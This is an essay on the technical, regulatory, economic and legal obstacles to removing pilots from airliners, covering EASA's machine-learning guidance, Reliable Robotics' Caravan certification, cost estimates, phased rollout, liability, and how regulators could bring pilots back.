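When ice blocks the airspeed tubes on a plane with pilots aboard, the autopilot disconnects and a warning sounds. The pilots set a nose angle and thrust that they know from training will give a safe speed, compare the readings and try to leave the icy air. If the manufacturer assumes that crews will do this reliably, it can classify the failure as "major", which means it is allowed to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours.

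With nobody aboard, the software can't hand over the aircraft. It has to recognize that the readings are wrong before it acts on them, hold a safe nose angle and thrust, and estimate the speed from satellite navigation and the last known wind. It also has to decide when to trust the tubes again, warn the controller that it may stray from its altitude, and land without good readings if they never return. A serious mistake could destroy the aircraft, so mishandling an icing event now counts as catastrophic and may happen at most once in a billion hours. If the tubes still ice up together once in 100,000 hours, the software may mishandle at most one in 10,000 of those events.

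The manufacturer can't just add a speed estimator to the old analysis. If two pitot tubes froze in the same way and agreed on a false speed, the computers would outvote the one good tube. A pilot might notice that the nose was too high for the displayed speed, but without a pilot, engineers would have to think of that check and program it. A remote supervisor might not help much, because they would see the same false speed a moment later.

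Airspeed readings also feed the stall warning, the engine controls and the limits on using the flaps. Each of these has its own failure analysis, and wherever an analysis relies on the crew following a procedure, engineers need another way to handle the failure. Other failures matter less without pilots. For example, false speeds on both pilots' displays are among the most serious failures today, but they are harmless if nobody is there to act on them. Engineers therefore have to regrade every failure and build a new safety case from the results. Successful supervised flights don't replace this work, because a monitoring pilot who takes over whenever the pitot tubes freeze is still providing protection that the aircraft will lose when the pilot leaves.

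### What EASA asks of machine learning

A safety case for an empty cockpit is harder to build if some of the software, such as a camera system that recognizes runways, learned its behaviour from data. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA asks for evidence that such a system works safely within stated operating conditions. The developer would have to specify, for example, whether the system may be used for landings in snow or at night, and show that the training images represent those conditions and are labelled correctly. Tests would have to cover both normal and unusual situations, and the developer would have to link the results to the aircraft's overall safety assessment.

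After a system is approved, EASA wants operators to detect declines in its performance and changes in the data it receives. For example, if an airport installs a new kind of runway lighting, the camera might recognize it less well than the old kind, even though no part has failed.

EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 goes no further than Level 2 and covers only machine learning from labelled examples and from unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA plans to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, and to generative AI.

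EASA's exploratory guidance, released in June 2026, covers reinforcement learning and Level 3 operations without a pilot aboard, but nobody could certify an airliner with it yet. The human role is the hardest part to carry over from Level 2. EASA expects that role to include alerts, training, a way to override the system and a way to recover from its errors. With no pilot aboard, a developer has to give each of those jobs to other software or to somebody on the ground, and then show that the replacement doesn't fail for the same reason as the system it protects.

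### Reliable Robotics' two certificates

Reliable Robotics is trying to certify the nearest real equivalent of the supervised stage, an autopilot system for the Cessna Caravan. It has applied for a supplemental type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of a major change to an already certified aircraft type. In 2022 the FAA accepted the rules that the system must meet. According to AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics' Certification Basis For Pilotless Technology*, the plan is for the autopilot to stay on from taxi to the end of the landing roll, "with a single pilot on board for abnormal procedures".

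The pilot programs the aircraft but doesn't touch the flight controls, as chief executive Robert Rose explained in Aviation Week's *Reliable Robotics' Certification Plan Formally Approved By FAA*. A second certificate would add better equipment for avoiding other aircraft and coping with a lost data link. The pilot could then move to a ground station.

Under the first certificate, the pilot still does the hardest work. According to AIN, the pilot aboard the company's test flights was there to help with engine failures, bird strikes, lost contact with the remote pilot and unanticipated failures. The pilotless version has to deal with all of these, so the second certificate will need much new evidence. Some of the hardware is already designed for flight without a pilot aboard. AIN's *FAA Accepts Reliable Robotics’ Certification Plans for Autonomous Flights* describes three flight computers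 that control two sets of actuators on each main control surface, which should let the system keep flying if one part fails.

The company's forecasts have slipped repeatedly.

| When the company made the forecast | First certificate, with a pilot aboard | Second certificate, with nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Second half of 2023 | No date |
| Mid-2023 | Early to mid-2025 | Possibly by the end of the decade |
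| April 2026 | 2028 | No date |
| October 2026 | April to October 2028 | Late 2029 at the earliest |

The 2028 target comes from *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System* (Alcock, 2026), and the October dates follow from *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes* (Dina, 2026). Rose told reporters in both 2023 and 2026 that the first certificate was 18 to 24 months away. The company made progress in between, including its flight with nobody aboard. But the FAA took more than four years to approve the certification plan after the company first submitted a draft, and that approval only settled what evidence the company had to produce. The company still had to test the aircraft, the simulator and every hardware component, and the FAA had to review the results.

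That is a delay of about five years for a small aircraft that one pilot is already allowed to fly. An airliner has far more systems to analyse and would need a change to the law requiring two pilots, so its manufacturer should expect at least as much trouble.

Reliable Robotics can fly sooner outside ordinary certification. The Pentagon has judged its fully uncrewed system airworthy for military operations, according to DroneXL (2026), and the company has a $17.4 million Air Force contract. It is also taking part in the federal trial that admits uncertified aircraft. In June 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026) said test operations were expected to start in August. The Albuquerque demonstration followed in October, with a safety pilot in the cabin, according to *Reliable Robotics hits a $1B valuation*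 (2026), an investment blog post by Nexithon Technologies.

### Paying for the software and the pilots

The savings from autonomous flight come only once the pilots have left. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that pilotless flight could save the aviation industry $35 billion a year, roughly what the world's airlines earned in net profit that year. Newer independent estimates are scarce, but the saving per pilot is probably larger now, because the largest American airlines agreed in 2023 to raise pilots' pay by about a third or more over roughly four years.

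Suppose an airline employs twelve pilots for each long-haul aircraft at $300,000 a year each, or $3.6 million in total. If the software costs $1 million a year per aircraft, the airline spends that much more than before while the pilots stay on as monitors. Once remote supervisors replace them at $600,000 a year, it spends $2 million a year less than it did originally.

After a ten-year supervised stage, the airline would need five years of flying without pilots to recover its extra spending, ignoring interest. At a discount rate of 8% a year, it would need just over eleven years, so it would break even about 21 years after installing the software, when many airliners are near retirement. If the supervised stage lasted fifteen years, the airline would never break even at that rate.

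These costs are invented, and cheaper software would improve the result. Still, an airline that expects a long supervised stage may decide not to buy the software. One that has already bought it may find it acceptable to keep both the automation and the crew, as many metro operators have.

The monitoring stage would be easier to pay for if it brought its own benefits. Reliable Robotics sells its first product as safety equipment, and Rose told Aviation Week that it should prevent loss of control, flying into terrain, fuel mismanagement and midair collisions. That is a good argument for small aircraft with one pilot, but two-pilot airliners rarely have such accidents, so their owners have less to gain.

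As the stage nears its end, the financial incentive shifts towards removing the pilots sooner. On the same figures, removing them from 1,000 aircraft would save $3 billion a year, so the airline would gain $250 million for each month it brought the date forward. Managers would then have a strong reason to dismiss a recent near miss as harmless. Freeze's claim that airlines measure their success by profit alone is too sweeping, since a fatal crash can ruin an airline, but a crash might never happen, while the savings would arrive every month.

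A shortage of pilots could add to the pressure. Few young people would borrow heavily to train for a job that airlines had announced they would abolish. An airline might therefore run short of monitoring pilots before the software was ready to fly without them.

### Choosing how to end the stage

Starting with cargo would put fewer people at risk and avoid having to persuade passengers, but it would not protect people under the flight path. In 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 freighter crashed into blocks of flats in Amsterdam, killing 39 people on the ground and the four aboard. Small freighters over thinly populated country, such as the Caravans in New Mexico, are a safer place to begin, but their record would provide little evidence about software for an A350. Large freighters would provide better evidence, because many are versions of passenger aircraft and could carry the same flight software.

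An airline could also remove pilots from a few routes first, perhaps those with reliable data links, moderate weather and several suitable airports along the way. The regulator would have to approve those airports as well as the planned destination, since the aircraft might have to divert to any of them because of a medical emergency or a closed runway. The airline would still employ pilots for its other routes, which would reduce the saving but keep people available who can fly.

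Moving the last pilot to the ground is almost as big a step as removing the pilot altogether, because the data link can fail and leave the aircraft to fly without a pilot's help. A supervisor on the ground is still useful for slower decisions, such as whether to divert for a sick passenger. An airline would save the most money by giving each supervisor many aircraft, but the supervisor would then have the least time for each one.

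Before the supervised stage begins, a regulator could set the threshold for removing the last pilot, while nobody yet knows which threshold will suit the airline. It might require a certain number of hours on an unchanged version of the software, a limit on near misses, and an independent reconstruction of every flight the pilots may have saved. The number of pilot interventions would be a poor measure, since an airline can manipulate it. A fixed date would be worse, given how far the dates for the Caravan have moved.

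The regulator also needs a rule for stopping. If the software hasn't reached the threshold after an agreed number of hours, the airline should have to redesign it or plan openly to keep its pilots. New kinds of failure will probably appear during this stage, so the regulator must be free to tighten the threshold. Loosening it should be much harder, perhaps requiring a public explanation and a new outside review each time.

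The most cautious plan would apply this kind of threshold separately to small freighters, then to large freighters on chosen routes, and finally to passenger flights on those routes. It would be slow, and the airline would pay for both pilots and software for most of that time.

### Who decides and who is liable

In the United States, the FAA would certify the aircraft and could change the two-pilot rule after public consultation, though Congress could overrule it. In the European Union, EASA certifies aircraft and drafts the operating rules, which the European Commission adopts after member states vote. An outside review matters because manufacturers and airlines would supply most of the evidence and have the most to gain from a favourable decision.

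Other countries can also refuse to let a pilotless aircraft fly over them. Under Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that underlies international aviation, an aircraft without a pilot needs special authorization from each member country it flies over. A flight from London to Singapore could need a dozen such permissions, and one refusal might force a long detour. This is another reason to expect the first large pilotless aircraft to fly domestic or ocean routes.

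Removing the last pilot might not change an airline's liability to passengers much. The Montreal Convention of 1999 already makes an airline pay up to roughly $200,000 per passenger for deaths and injuries in accidents on most international flights, whoever was at fault. Above that amount, the airline can avoid paying only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame.

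More would change for the manufacturer. After a crash today, it can often point to something the pilots did. With an empty cockpit, it would mostly lose that defence, and the airline would try to recover its losses from whoever made the software. Bereaved families could sue the maker too. A new EU directive explicitly counts software as a product in such cases. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

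Responsibility during the flight is harder to assign. Aviation law gives the pilot in command final authority over an aircraft. If that person becomes a remote supervisor who watches ten aircraft and can't fly any of them by hand, they would be legally responsible for events they could hardly influence. EASA still lists who remains responsible under advanced automation among the questions authorities should ask developers. Regulators could settle this in the approval by stating which decisions the supervisor is responsible for and which the manufacturer is responsible for, instead of leaving it to a court after a crash.

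### Bringing pilots back

Suppose that three years after the pilots leave, a crash reveals a software fault in every aircraft in the fleet. The regulator could ground the fleet until engineers fix it, or require pilots again if the aircraft still have cockpits and enough people can still fly them.

Pilots' qualifications lapse quickly, as do their skills. US airline pilots must requalify if they haven't made at least three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. An airline with a thousand long-haul aircraft would need about 12,000 pilots. If each pair needed eight four-hour simulator sessions, retraining them all would take 192,000 simulator hours, or eight months on 40 simulators running 20 hours a day. That assumes the airline could find enough instructors and that the former pilots were willing to return, when many would have retired or found other work. After the pandemic, American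 airlines that had encouraged early retirement spent many months clearing their training backlogs, even though the profession had shrunk for only a year or two.

Grounding pilotless aircraft would also disrupt air travel more than past groundings have. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, airlines could fly other models. If one manufacturer's software flew most of a country's short-haul aircraft without pilots, a single fault could stop much of the country's air travel.

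An airline can prepare for this by keeping cockpits in its aircraft and pilots on part of its schedule. If pilots flew a third of the flights, by hand often enough to stay in practice, the airline could keep that third running after a failure and use those pilots to retrain others. But it would still have to pay about a third of its pilot costs. Airlines are unlikely to do this voluntarily, so the regulator would probably have to require it for the first several years, and limit how many of a country's flights any one version of the software may fly alone.

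The regulator could also test the arrangement before anyone needs it. Once a year, it could pick twenty pilotless aircraft without warning, tell the airline to fly them with crews, and measure how long the airline takes to do so. If the airline took longer each year, the regulator could stop it from removing more pilots while there were still enough to train new ones.
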